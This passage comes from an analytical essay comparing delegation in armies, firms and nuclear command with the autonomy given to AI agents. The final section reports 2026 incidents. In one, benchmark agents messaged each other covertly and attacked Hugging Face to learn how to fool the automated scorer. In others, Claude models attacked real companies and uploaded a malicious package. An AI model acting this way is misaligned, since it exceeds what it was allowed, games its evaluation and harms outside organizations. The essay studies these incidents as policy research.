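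An officer watching from the air could direct artillery and keep neighboring units from firing on each other. But he could see little through the jungle, and the captain had to answer his questions in the middle of a fight. Most of the evidence that this supervision did harm comes from officers' later recollections, so the size of the harm is hard to judge. The case does show that better communications can reduce delegation without anyone deciding to reduce it, because superiors intervened once they could do so easily.

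### Why some technologies centralize and others delegate

Economists have found a similar pattern in companies. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) begins with two jobs that technology changed in opposite ways. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Faster communication has since made ambassadors more like spokespeople. Nurses now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they can look up the information.

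Their theory treats delegation as a choice between knowing and asking. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a manager. Let $z$ be the share of all types of problem that a worker learns to solve, starting with the most common, and $F(z)$ the share of daily work that those types make up. If learning every type would cost $k$, and asking the manager about everything would cost $q$, the firm wants to minimize

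$$kz + q\,(1 - F(z)).$$

Suppose that $F(z) = 1-(1-z)^2$, so common problems take up most of the day. With $k = 1$ and $q = 2$, workers settle about 94% of their problems alone in the arrangement that takes the least total effort. Halving the effort of asking lowers that share to 75%, while halving the effort of learning instead raises it to 98%. Easier communication therefore moves decisions up to the manager, and easier learning moves them down to the worker.

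Bloom and colleagues combined technology records with interviews of plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. They measured how much each manager could decide about investment, hiring, new products and sales without headquarters. Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy at firms with enterprise resource planning, software that puts a company's orders, stocks and finances in one system. They had about 0.19 less at firms with an intranet, a private data link between sites. Both effects are modest, and the intranet effect is barely statistically significant.

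Companies that already trusted their managers may also have bought different software. To address this, Bloom and colleagues use a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, is based, because firms nearby were more likely to adopt such systems. The resulting estimates have the same direction but are several times larger. They concede that distance predicts adoption less strongly than they would like, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

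The theory fits the military cases fairly well. Radios and helicopters made it easier for subordinates to ask and for commanders to interfere, while the German army's map exercises and shared doctrine made it easier for a captain to know what to do. The theory makes no single prediction for AI agents, because both asking and knowing are getting easier. Better models have more knowledge to draw on, but an agent can also send its owner a question instantly. If the main limit becomes people's time to answer, the theory supports letting agents decide more for themselves.

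### The US Army after Vietnam

In October 1973, the armies of Egypt, Syria and Israel lost more tanks in under three weeks than the US Army kept in Europe. American officers expected a Soviet attack on West Germany to be at least as destructive, and to come from a larger army. General William DePuy, who ran the Army's new training and doctrine command, responded with the 1976 edition of *FM 100-5*, the Army's main manual on how to fight.

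Fear of the Soviet army drove the manual and made the Army want faster decisions, but the Army did not want junior officers to make more of them. Under the manual's "active defense", commanders would identify the main Soviet attacks and move units sideways to meet them. Only someone who could see the whole front could direct those moves. Generals were to concentrate the forces, colonels to direct the battle and captains to fight it. DePuy had served in Normandy in 1944 with a division that suffered badly from poor leadership and training, and he doubted that hastily trained soldiers could do much without detailed direction.

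Critics inside and outside the Army objected that the plan relied on generals guessing correctly and on units moving under fire. General Donn Starry, who had commanded a corps in Germany, also worried that the defense might stop the first wave of Soviet divisions and then collapse under the next. He succeeded DePuy in 1977, and the 1982 edition of the manual introduced AirLand Battle, which called for attacks deep behind the Soviet front to break up the later waves. The manual assumed jammed radios, scattered units and perhaps nuclear weapons, so subordinates had to be able to continue on their commander's intent when they lost contact. It made initiative one of four basic principles, along with depth, agility and synchronization.

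Other conditions had changed too. The Army had relied on volunteers since 1973, and in the early 1980s it opened a training center in the California desert, where units fought a skilled opposing force stationed there and then reviewed their mistakes with instructors. It also studied the Germans. In 1980, DePuy attended a conference where two former Wehrmacht generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, planned how they would defend part of West Germany.

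The British Army also loosened control in the 1980s, largely because of General Nigel Bagnall, who commanded British and then allied forces in Germany before becoming head of the army in 1985. Bagnall wanted a mobile defense rather than a fixed one, and thought it would work only if junior commanders could act without waiting for orders. The army adopted mission command and published its first formal statement of doctrine in 1989. It faced the same Soviet threat as the Americans and had even fewer troops to lose to mistakes.

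### Doctrine and practice

Synchronization, the fourth principle of AirLand Battle, pushed the army back toward central control. In the 1991 Gulf War, the main American armored corps advanced with its divisions closely aligned, partly so they would not fire on one another. Critics have blamed this caution for the escape of part of Iraq's Republican Guard, although the early ceasefire also contributed.

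The US Army later scattered its units among towns and villages in Iraq and Afghanistan, where captains and lieutenants had to make decisions that no general could keep track of. In 2012, the Army published a new manual that treated mission command as its basic philosophy and used the term in place of "command and control". Its principles included mutual trust, disciplined initiative and acceptance of prudent risk. The 2019 revision restored command and control as the broader term, put competence first among the principles, and tied the amount of delegation more explicitly to the situation. By then the Army was again preparing to fight well-armed states in large battles, which require more coordination than patrols do.

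In practice, commanders gave subordinates less freedom than either text allowed. Lythgoe writes that the Army's advice to balance control and freedom often produces too much control, because commanders distrust their subordinates, dislike uncertainty and avoid risk. This is an instructor's judgment and isn't based on a survey. Lythgoe also argues that commanders should base the level of control on what the operation demands, not on how much they trust people. This is only partly convincing, because trust includes an estimate of how often a subordinate will choose well, and a commander who ignores it may delegate to someone who will lose the battle.

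A count of the Army's requirements gives better evidence of the gap. Leonard Wong of the US Army War College found in 2002 that company commanders had to fit 297 days' worth of requirements into 256 available training days a year. That left them little chance to practice making decisions. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Stephen Gerras reported that officers routinely dealt with impossible requirements by certifying that they had done things they had not. Their superiors had more control on paper but less accurate information than before.

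Habits of tight control are hard to break in peacetime. No enemy punishes a battalion for waiting for permission, but a training accident or an embarrassing news story can end a commander's career. A superior who requires another approval is little affected by the delay, which falls on subordinates.

### Rulers who feared their own officers

The American and British governments could loosen control without worrying that a successful general would overthrow them, but many rulers could not. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) explains why such a ruler might deliberately weaken an army he needs. An officer who can win battles may also be able to seize the capital. A coup can remove a ruler overnight, whereas insurgencies, street protests and even most invasions leave some time to respond. Rulers with weak political institutions and a history of conflict with their officers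 therefore tend to guard against coups first, even when a foreign enemy is strong.

Rulers who fear a coup tighten control of their armies in four ways, according to Talmadge. They promote loyal officers and sometimes get rid of talented ones, restrict realistic training, concentrate command at the top, and keep officers from sharing information with each other. Each of these makes it harder for officers to conspire, but also makes it harder for the army to fight. A ruler could instead build a separate guard force and let the regular army train properly, but Talmadge doubts that a ruler who seriously fears a coup would rely on that alone.

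North and South Vietnam make a useful comparison because both were poor, rural, authoritarian former French colonies whose politicians interfered heavily in the army. South Vietnam's first president, Ngo Dinh Diem, faced a coup threat from his chief of staff in 1954, an attempted coup in 1960 and the bombing of his palace by two pilots in 1962. He bypassed the general staff and gave orders directly to corps and division commanders. He and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, kept separate chains of command for the paratroopers, marines and rangers so that they could call on one force if another rebelled. They also moved commanders often so that troops would not become too attached to them.

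American advisers pressed South Vietnam's army to train more, with little success. In the first half of 1969, 66% of its maneuver battalions did no training, and only 4% did a month or more. North Vietnam's single ruling party faced almost no danger of a coup, and its army promoted on merit, trained hard and gave field commanders real authority. Both armies were under close political control, so interference alone cannot explain the difference; what each government feared also mattered.

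An exception within South Vietnam's army supports the argument. The 1st Division, stationed near the northern border, operated much like its North Vietnamese opponents. It faced the strongest conventional threat and was too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. It also had an unusually good commander from 1966, Ngo Quang Truong, so geography may not fully explain the difference. Talmadge presents the comparison as an early test of the theory. Much of the evidence on the South comes from American advisers, who had some reason to blame their ally.

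The American presence removed much of the pressure to change. When South Vietnamese units fought badly, it usually led to more American help rather than reform in Saigon. A competitor that someone else protects can keep an inefficient command system for a long time.

### When the outside threat becomes worse

Saddam Hussein, whose party had taken power through coups, reportedly compared the Iraqi army to a pet tiger. *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (Bharadvaj and Woods, 2022) reports that when he invaded Iran in September 1980, Baghdad sent orders directly to local units and even specified the size of trenches. Baghdad also directed troops into bloody fights for cities when oil fields and highways mattered more. An Iraqi general quoted in the paper described nine divisions advancing along nine roads, with no main effort.

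By 1982 Iran was invading Iraq. Saddam had some commanders shot for failure, but he also began promoting officers who had fought well and enlarging the Republican Guard. The changes went further after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986. Iraq retook Faw within two days in April 1988. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013), which draws on captured Iraqi records, attributes the improvement to a change in Saddam's view of what threatened him. After the war his old fears returned, and Iraq again fought poorly in 1991 and 2003.

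It is debatable how much of this was delegation. The military analyst Kenneth Pollack argues that the Iraqi general staff won its battles of 1988 by writing detailed plans and rehearsing them repeatedly. On that account, Saddam gave his generals more authority, but captains still had to follow a set plan. Bharadvaj and Woods give the army less credit and think Iraq held out mainly because of foreign support. The case is therefore better evidence that a frightened ruler can give up some control than that the lower ranks began to act on their own initiative.

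Stalin changed faster. He had purged the Soviet officer corps in the late 1930s, and Talmadge counts the Red Army of 1937–41 among the armies that rulers organized to prevent coups. Stalin gave officers sole command of their units in August 1940, but within a month of the German invasion in June 1941 he again made them share command with political commissars, who could block their orders. He restored sole command in October 1942, with the Germans in Stalingrad, but kept supervising his senior generals closely. By then the war had lasted 16 months and caused millions of casualties.

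### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Three months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Bharadvaj and Woods saw in the Russian army the same four problems that Talmadge had described, although they discuss Russia only briefly. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a report by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues for the British defense institute RUSI, gives more detail. It describes planning so secret that many Russian units learned they were going to war only shortly beforehand. Units also tended to repeat failing attacks until a superior changed the order. The report relies heavily on Ukrainian military data, and Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general, so it is better evidence of what Russian units did than of why they did it.

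The Kremlin's distrust of independent commanders is partly justified. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that had fought for Russia with its own leaders and heavy weapons, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column toward Moscow. The next month General Ivan Popov lost command of an army in southern Ukraine after complaining to his superiors about casualties and exhausted troops. Other generals could see from his dismissal that honest reporting might lose them their commands. Russia's size has let it absorb losses that would have ruined a smaller country, which weakens the pressure to delegate.

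Ukraine met more of the conditions. It had been reforming its army with Western help since 2014, faced the loss of its independence, and had little reason to fear a coup. In the first weeks, small units around Kyiv often fought with little direction from above. But many senior officers had trained in the Soviet system, and the army expanded faster than it could train staff officers. Cheap drones then gave headquarters live video of individual squads, and frontline officers complained that generals used it to direct them. In May 2025 a battalion commander in the 47th Brigade, Oleksandr Shyrshyn, publicly asked to leave his post in protest at orders he considered senseless. As in Vietnam, commanders intervened more when they could see more, even though this army was fighting for its country's survival.

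### Decentralized firms in a recession

Recessions let researchers compare many similar organizations under the same shock, which wars rarely do. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) measured how much authority plant managers had before the 2008–09 financial crisis and then followed sales. The data came from interviews with manufacturing firms in ten countries, where 1,330 firms had the necessary sales data, and from a separate US Census survey of 8,774 plants.

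In the hardest-hit industries of the international sample, where exports fell, sales dropped by about 8.2% a year at decentralized firms and 11.8% at centralized ones. In other industries the two groups did about equally well. The pattern was nearly the same among the American plants, where decentralized plants had a relative advantage of 3.5 percentage points. Decentralized firms in badly hit industries were also less likely to go bankrupt.

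The reason seems to be turbulence rather than the fall in demand itself. Aghion and colleagues measured turbulence by counting how many products American plants added or dropped. Delegation gave little protection where demand collapsed but the range of products stayed stable. It helped where conditions were changing quickly and local managers knew things that headquarters did not. Firms did not choose their structure at random, so some hidden difference, such as better managers, could still explain part of the result.

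The study also suggests why competition is slow to change how firms are organized. If a firm was more decentralized than others in one year, between 71% and 96.5% of that difference remained the next year, depending on the survey. At those rates, half of the difference would take two to 19 years to disappear. The published version, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), keeps the main finding but adds that decentralization "will be suboptimal in many environments". A firm could therefore stay centralized through years of calm without falling behind, and discover the disadvantage only in a crisis, when it had no time to reorganize.

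### Cases against conditions

The table combines dispersed forces and poor communications in one column, since both make it hard for superiors to supervise.

| Case | Defeat or feared opponent | Hard to supervise | Trained to decide | Rulers trusted officers | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1806–88 | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Yes | Loosened unevenly |
| Royal Navy before Jutland | Only in the last years | In smoke and darkness | No, trained to wait | Yes | Tightened |
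| US Army in Vietnam | Not in most battles | No | Mixed | Yes | Tightened |
| US Army, 1976–82 | Yes | Expected to be | Increasingly | Yes | Loosened, more in doctrine than in practice |
| British Army, 1980s | Yes | Expected to be | Yes | Yes | Loosened |
| Most of South Vietnam's army | Yes, with American protection | Often | Seldom | No | Stayed tight |
| South Vietnam's 1st Division | Yes | Yes | Yes | More than elsewhere | Loosened |
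| Iraq, 1980 | Not before it invaded | Partly | Seldom | No | Stayed tight |
| Iraq, 1986–88 | Yes | Partly | In the best units | Somewhat more | Loosened for generals |
| Soviet Union, 1941–42 | Yes | Yes | Few survivors of the purges | Not at first, then more | Tightened, then loosened for officers |
| Russia since 2022 | Yes, once the quick victory failed | Partly | Seldom | No | Stayed mostly tight |
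| Ukraine since 2022 | Yes | At first | Mixed | Mostly | Loosened, then partly tightened |

Competition encouraged armies to delegate but did not force them to. Every army in the table that loosened control had lost a war or feared an opponent. Yet South Vietnam and Russia also faced dangerous opponents and kept tight control, and the US Army first responded to the Soviet threat with a plan that generals would direct. Israel, surrounded by enemies, reduced its brigades' independence after 1956 and fought better as a result. A strong opponent may exploit an army's slowness or its poor coordination, so competition can favor either looser or tighter control.

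Armies changed fastest when failure was immediate and obvious, and slowest during long periods of peace. Stalin took 16 months, with an enemy deep inside his country, and Saddam took about six years. The US Army took nine years after leaving Vietnam to change its doctrine, and Lythgoe was still criticizing its practice almost four decades later.

Diem, Thieu, Saddam and Vladimir Putin resisted delegation for much the same reason: the people given authority could use it against them. Their resistance was harmful but not irrational, and it lasted longest where a powerful ally or a very large country could absorb the harm. It did not always protect them. Diem's generals overthrew and killed him in 1963, and the state he had founded lost the war in 1975.

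## Whether limits last in nuclear and autonomous weapons

The use of nuclear weapons is the best example of a decision that governments have reserved for their top leaders through decades of rivalry. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Harry Truman told the army not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. In 1948 his government made it general policy that only the president decides on nuclear use. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But American and Soviet leaders made secret arrangements for others to order a nuclear strike if the leaders were dead or out of reach.

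### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the basic difficulty of nuclear control the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, because an enemy might otherwise risk a surprise attack, but they must never work without such an order. The defense publication War on the Rocks describes governments moving "back and forth between delegative and assertive postures" depending on how urgent they think retaliation would be. In an assertive posture, leaders keep the means of launching to themselves, while in a delegative one, lower-level commanders can launch without further help.

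The two-person rule shows the trade-off. American forces let nobody be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the equipment to launch one. In the underground control centers for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach. Suppose each officer has a probability $u$ of trying to launch without orders and a probability $f$ of failing to carry out a genuine order. If the officers act independently, the risks for the pair are

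$$P(\text{unauthorized launch}) = u^2, \qquad P(\text{failure to launch}) = 1-(1-f)^2.$$

If, for illustration, $u$ is 0.001 and $f$ is 0.01, adding the second officer cuts the risk of an unauthorized launch from one in a thousand to one in a million and raises the risk of a failure to launch from 1% to about 2%. That is a very good tradeoff, but it depends on the officers acting independently. A convincing false order could deceive both of them, and the rule doesn't protect against a foolish order from the president.

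### The coded locks of 1962

By 1960 the United States had deployed thousands of nuclear weapons across Western Europe, some for use by allied forces. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than one American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" and about "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

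President John F. Kennedy adopted the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right numbers. On June 6, 1962, he signed the order now filed as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American troops. The people guarding a weapon could no longer use it without a code that someone else held. The lock added little delay, since headquarters could send the code with the order to fire.

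The locks spread slowly beyond Europe, and the forces most worried about failing to fire were the slowest to accept them. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on the long-range missiles until officials had considered a feasibility study. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles and long-range bombers, had later set the missiles' codes to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines could launch without codes held ashore until the 1990s, since a crew that had lost contact might still have to retaliate.

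### What Eisenhower authorized

As Soviet bombers and then missiles came within range of Washington, American planners began to fear decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off before they can order a response. If only the president could give that order, killing one person might disarm the country, and a lock on the weapons would not prevent that.

Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this by giving commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he started in the mid-1950s with the air defense of American territory, where bombers might arrive before anyone could reach him. He soon supported broader instructions letting certain commanders respond to other kinds of attack. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* of 1956 left it to the president to decide what to authorize in advance, so giving this permission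 was within his authority.

The draft *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) allowed commanders to use only the size and number of weapons necessary, against only the necessary military targets, and required them to report to the president immediately. Prussian officers had acted first and reported afterward in much the same way, though with far smaller forces. Eisenhower approved detailed instructions in late 1959. The instructions for the head of Strategic Air Command, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, covered a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, prescribed procedures had confirmed it, and the commander could not communicate with the Joint Chiefs. Censors have removed the words that follow, so the published text doesn't show what he could then do.

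These conditions would pass the earlier test for standing instructions, because Eisenhower could describe in advance the cases in which a commander would act. But they still left room for judgment. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in force, and the next year he ordered the locks. The two policies were compatible because the locks took control away from the people who handled weapons, while predelegation gave it to a few generals far above them.

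The public learned of this decades later. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) established that in the early 1960s top commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and in 2001 the archive published Eisenhower's instructions. It is less certain how far down the chain of command this authority went. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command as a government consultant, wrote in his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the commander in the Pacific had passed it on to officers below him. This is one person's testimony, though his work put him in a position to know.

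Lyndon Johnson narrowed the instructions in October 1968, after advisers pointed out that the instructions could require a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China even in response to an accidental or conventional attack. It is not clear when predelegation ended. The United States also reduced the need for predelegation by making its leaders harder to cut off. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command kept a command post in the air at all times, with a general on board. Missiles at sea also helped, because a president who knew that some of them would survive had less reason to hurry.

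### Perimeter and the same fear in Moscow

The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system, called Perimeter, to allow retaliation if a strike killed the country's leaders. It went on duty in 1985, and Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand". Most of what is known about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers, including Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it, and from *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman. No Soviet order comparable to Eisenhower's instructions has been published. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but he didn't explain how it worked.

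In these accounts, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would detect the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while other equipment checked for contact with the General Staff. If the system detected explosions and found no contact, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it.

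Work on Perimeter began in the 1970s and seemed more urgent after 1983, when the United States started deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet leaders believed these could hit Moscow within minutes. Yarynich defended the system, arguing that it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the attack was real.

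Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, makes the opposite case about delegation in general, and argues that keeping forces constantly ready for lower-level commanders to use early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side has crossed the other's declared limits. But Perimeter was supposed to transfer authority only after nuclear explosions, whereas Arceneaux is worried about commanders who can act before any have occurred. Both arguments imply that the timing of delegation matters as much as whether it happens.

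In IST's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority*, the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually gives up sole control of the ability to use its weapons, whether or not it also delegates the authority to use them. A submarine captain, for example, may be able to fire without being authorized to. In a crisis, governments have to move weapons out of storage and prepare them, so physical control weakens just when mistakes are most likely. In an extreme case, a North Korean law of September 2022 calls for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. Outsiders don't know what would happen in such an attack, and North Korea has an obvious reason to make the threat sound as certain as possible.

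### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows

Rules for autonomous weapons were weaker from the start. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each shot, although people often read it that way.

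An operator could satisfy the directive by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, what kinds of target it may attack and how long it may operate. The weapon then selects objects that match the description. On the invoice ladder, this is a trigger or a standing instruction, depending on how precisely the operator described the targets. American officials have argued that what counts as appropriate should vary with the weapon and the circumstances. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship has only seconds to fire, and requiring a click for each missile would make it useless.

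The directive restricts autonomous weapons mainly by requiring senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use. Systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt if a person supervises them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military needs. Eisenhower also made his first exception for air defense, so both rules loosened first where an attack left the least time to ask for approval.

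Human supervision is a weak safeguard when operators have little time to decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's operators had about a minute to question the computer's classification, and they accepted it.

Jamming adds to the pressure, because a drone that waits for instructions is likely to miss when it loses the radio link to its pilot. Manufacturers in Ukraine and Russia have therefore fitted some drones with software that follows a target the pilot has already chosen. Letting such a drone pick another target after losing the first would require no new kind of weapon. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones capable of striking independently have already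 been used in a few conflicts, although widespread use has not begun.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to affirm because neither leader wanted to give up that decision to a machine. Their statement did not define control or provide a way to verify compliance. It also left open how much a president, who might have less than ten minutes to respond, could rely on an AI system's warning of an attack.

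Two years later Donald Trump and Xi seemed to go further. After they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes a narrower agreement about major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

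An agreement on major strikes might cover a few decisions in a war, while one on all military decisions would cover every drone and every defensive gun. Requiring a person to be "involved" is also a weak limit, because Perimeter's duty officers were involved, and a person who switches on a weapon in the morning is involved in whatever it attacks that afternoon.

### The Geneva decision of November 21, 2026

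States have been trying to write international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), provisionally describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the November 2026 conference start negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

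In talks on legal rules for AI weapons, ninety-eight states could not override one state's opposition. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. Under the text at around two in the morning, the states were still to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the prohibitions had been removed and the states were to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but JURIST and ABC News describe the same outcome.

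The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and the states will decide afterward whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. This is partly true, since an army that attacks civilians with an autonomous weapon breaks the same law as one that attacks them with rifles. But those laws regulate what armies attack and how much harm they may do, and they assume that people make the decisions. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

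The same convention did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely. But few armies thought they needed those lasers to win, whereas several now expect autonomous drones to be decisive.

| Limit | Form | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the president may order American nuclear use | Presidential orders, military discipline and, for many weapons, coded locks | American forces, but not the president |
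| Directive 3000.09 | Internal Pentagon policy | Pentagon staff, unless their leaders waive or change it |
| US–China statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Political statement | Nobody, legally |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | An official's account of a conversation | Nobody, legally |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Mandate to draft a text | The expert group has to work on a text; no weapon is restricted |

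### Which features AI agents share

Nuclear limits have lasted partly because a president loses power if a colonel can start a war, which has given every president a personal reason to keep the locks in place. But presidents also faced competitive pressure, and Eisenhower responded by delegating authority to use nuclear weapons, which the locks could not prevent. In an AI company, software permissions can keep an agent from starting its own work, but the company's managers control the permissions. Even permissions that work perfectly can't stop managers from giving the agent more freedom because a competitor has done so.

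Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the necessary uranium or plutonium is hard to make and fairly easy to guard. Rivals can therefore identify each other and sometimes bargain. They also benefit from each other's safeguards. The Kennedy administration publicly described its new nuclear weapon locks in 1962, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. By contrast, many thousands of businesses can run AI agents, and a company may even profit when a competitor's agent annoys the competitor's customers. It has more reason to care about a competitor's safeguards if one bad incident would bring regulation on the whole industry.

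Physical locks have no close equivalent for software that a business runs on its own computers. Someone who steals a locked bomb still needs the code, and some locks disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. A business that runs both the model and its harness can remove a limit by editing the harness. A bank or cloud provider can enforce a stronger limit by refusing a payment or deletion unless a person confirms it, because the company that controls the check then gains nothing from the agent's speed. Two-person approval also carries over to such actions, but not if the second approver is another copy of the same model. The copies are likely to make the same mistake, so the risk would be much closer to that of one approver than to that of two independent ones.

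Officers rehearse nuclear launches constantly, but no president has ordered a real one since 1945, so requiring officers to wait for the president's order has delayed almost no attacks. Approving ordinary agent tasks would take much more of people's time. If a company's agents propose 10,000 tasks a day and each needs one minute of a person's attention, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days just to approve or reject them. Nobody knows whether the nuclear limits would have held in the kind of war that would strain them most, because no two nuclear powers have fought one.

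The strongest reason to keep nuclear decisions from subordinates is that an error could do enormous harm, which is true of few things agents do. By the earlier formula, if a wrong launch did a million times as much harm as a right one did good, a subordinate would have to be right more than 99.9999% of the time. If an unnecessary invoice reminder does as much harm to goodwill as a useful one does good by bringing in money, the agent has to be right just over half the time. The nuclear precedent therefore supports human control over a short list of actions, such as breaking into outside systems or destroying the only copy of a company's records, much better than it supports a ban on all self-started work. An agent that can make thousands of small errors overnight is an intermediate case, and a cap on how many tasks it may start would address that risk more directly.

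Cybersecurity is probably where the owners of agents will feel the most pressure to authorize action in advance, as Eisenhower did. An intruder can copy a company's files within minutes while the staff are asleep, so an agent that waits until morning for permission to disconnect a server may be too late. Owners can state fairly clear conditions for when an agent may act, as Eisenhower tried to do for his commanders. They could also pay someone to stay awake, roughly as Strategic Air Command did by keeping a general in the air for 29 years.

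## How AI agents differ from junior officers

Armies could trust captains to act on their own initiative because they had some influence over them. A captain had trained with the officers who would judge him and had a fair idea of what they wanted. He could lose his career or his life in a disaster, and he was loyal to the same country as his superiors. He also had good reason not to ask first, since a reply might take most of a day. Incidents and tests from 2026 show that some of these conditions are absent for AI agents and others are different.

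### The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack test programs through a specified flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release.

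In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four smaller incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it recognized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

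Much of the evidence about models' motives comes from the reasoning they write down as they work, which is an imperfect guide. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems apparently because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that this claim was too strong to base only on what the models wrote.

### Shared training and shared mistakes

German officers worked through map problems together for years so they could predict each other's decisions, whereas copies of one model are alike from the start. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without background, possibly because the same or a similar model had written them. Two agents also seem to have independently invented the same kind of personal mailbox, about five hours apart.

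But only the agents share this likeness, whereas the map exercises also made captains and their superiors familiar with each other. An agent may know its owner only from instructions and files.

Likeness also makes mistakes arrive together. At Königgrätz, Bonin waited for orders and Alvensleben marched, so the Prussian army did not depend on every corps commander making the right choice. Copies of one model in the same situation are more likely to make the same choice. Suppose a company runs $n$ agents, and the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is $\rho$, where 0 means they fail independently and 1 means they always fail together. The share of agents that go wrong then varies as much as it would among only

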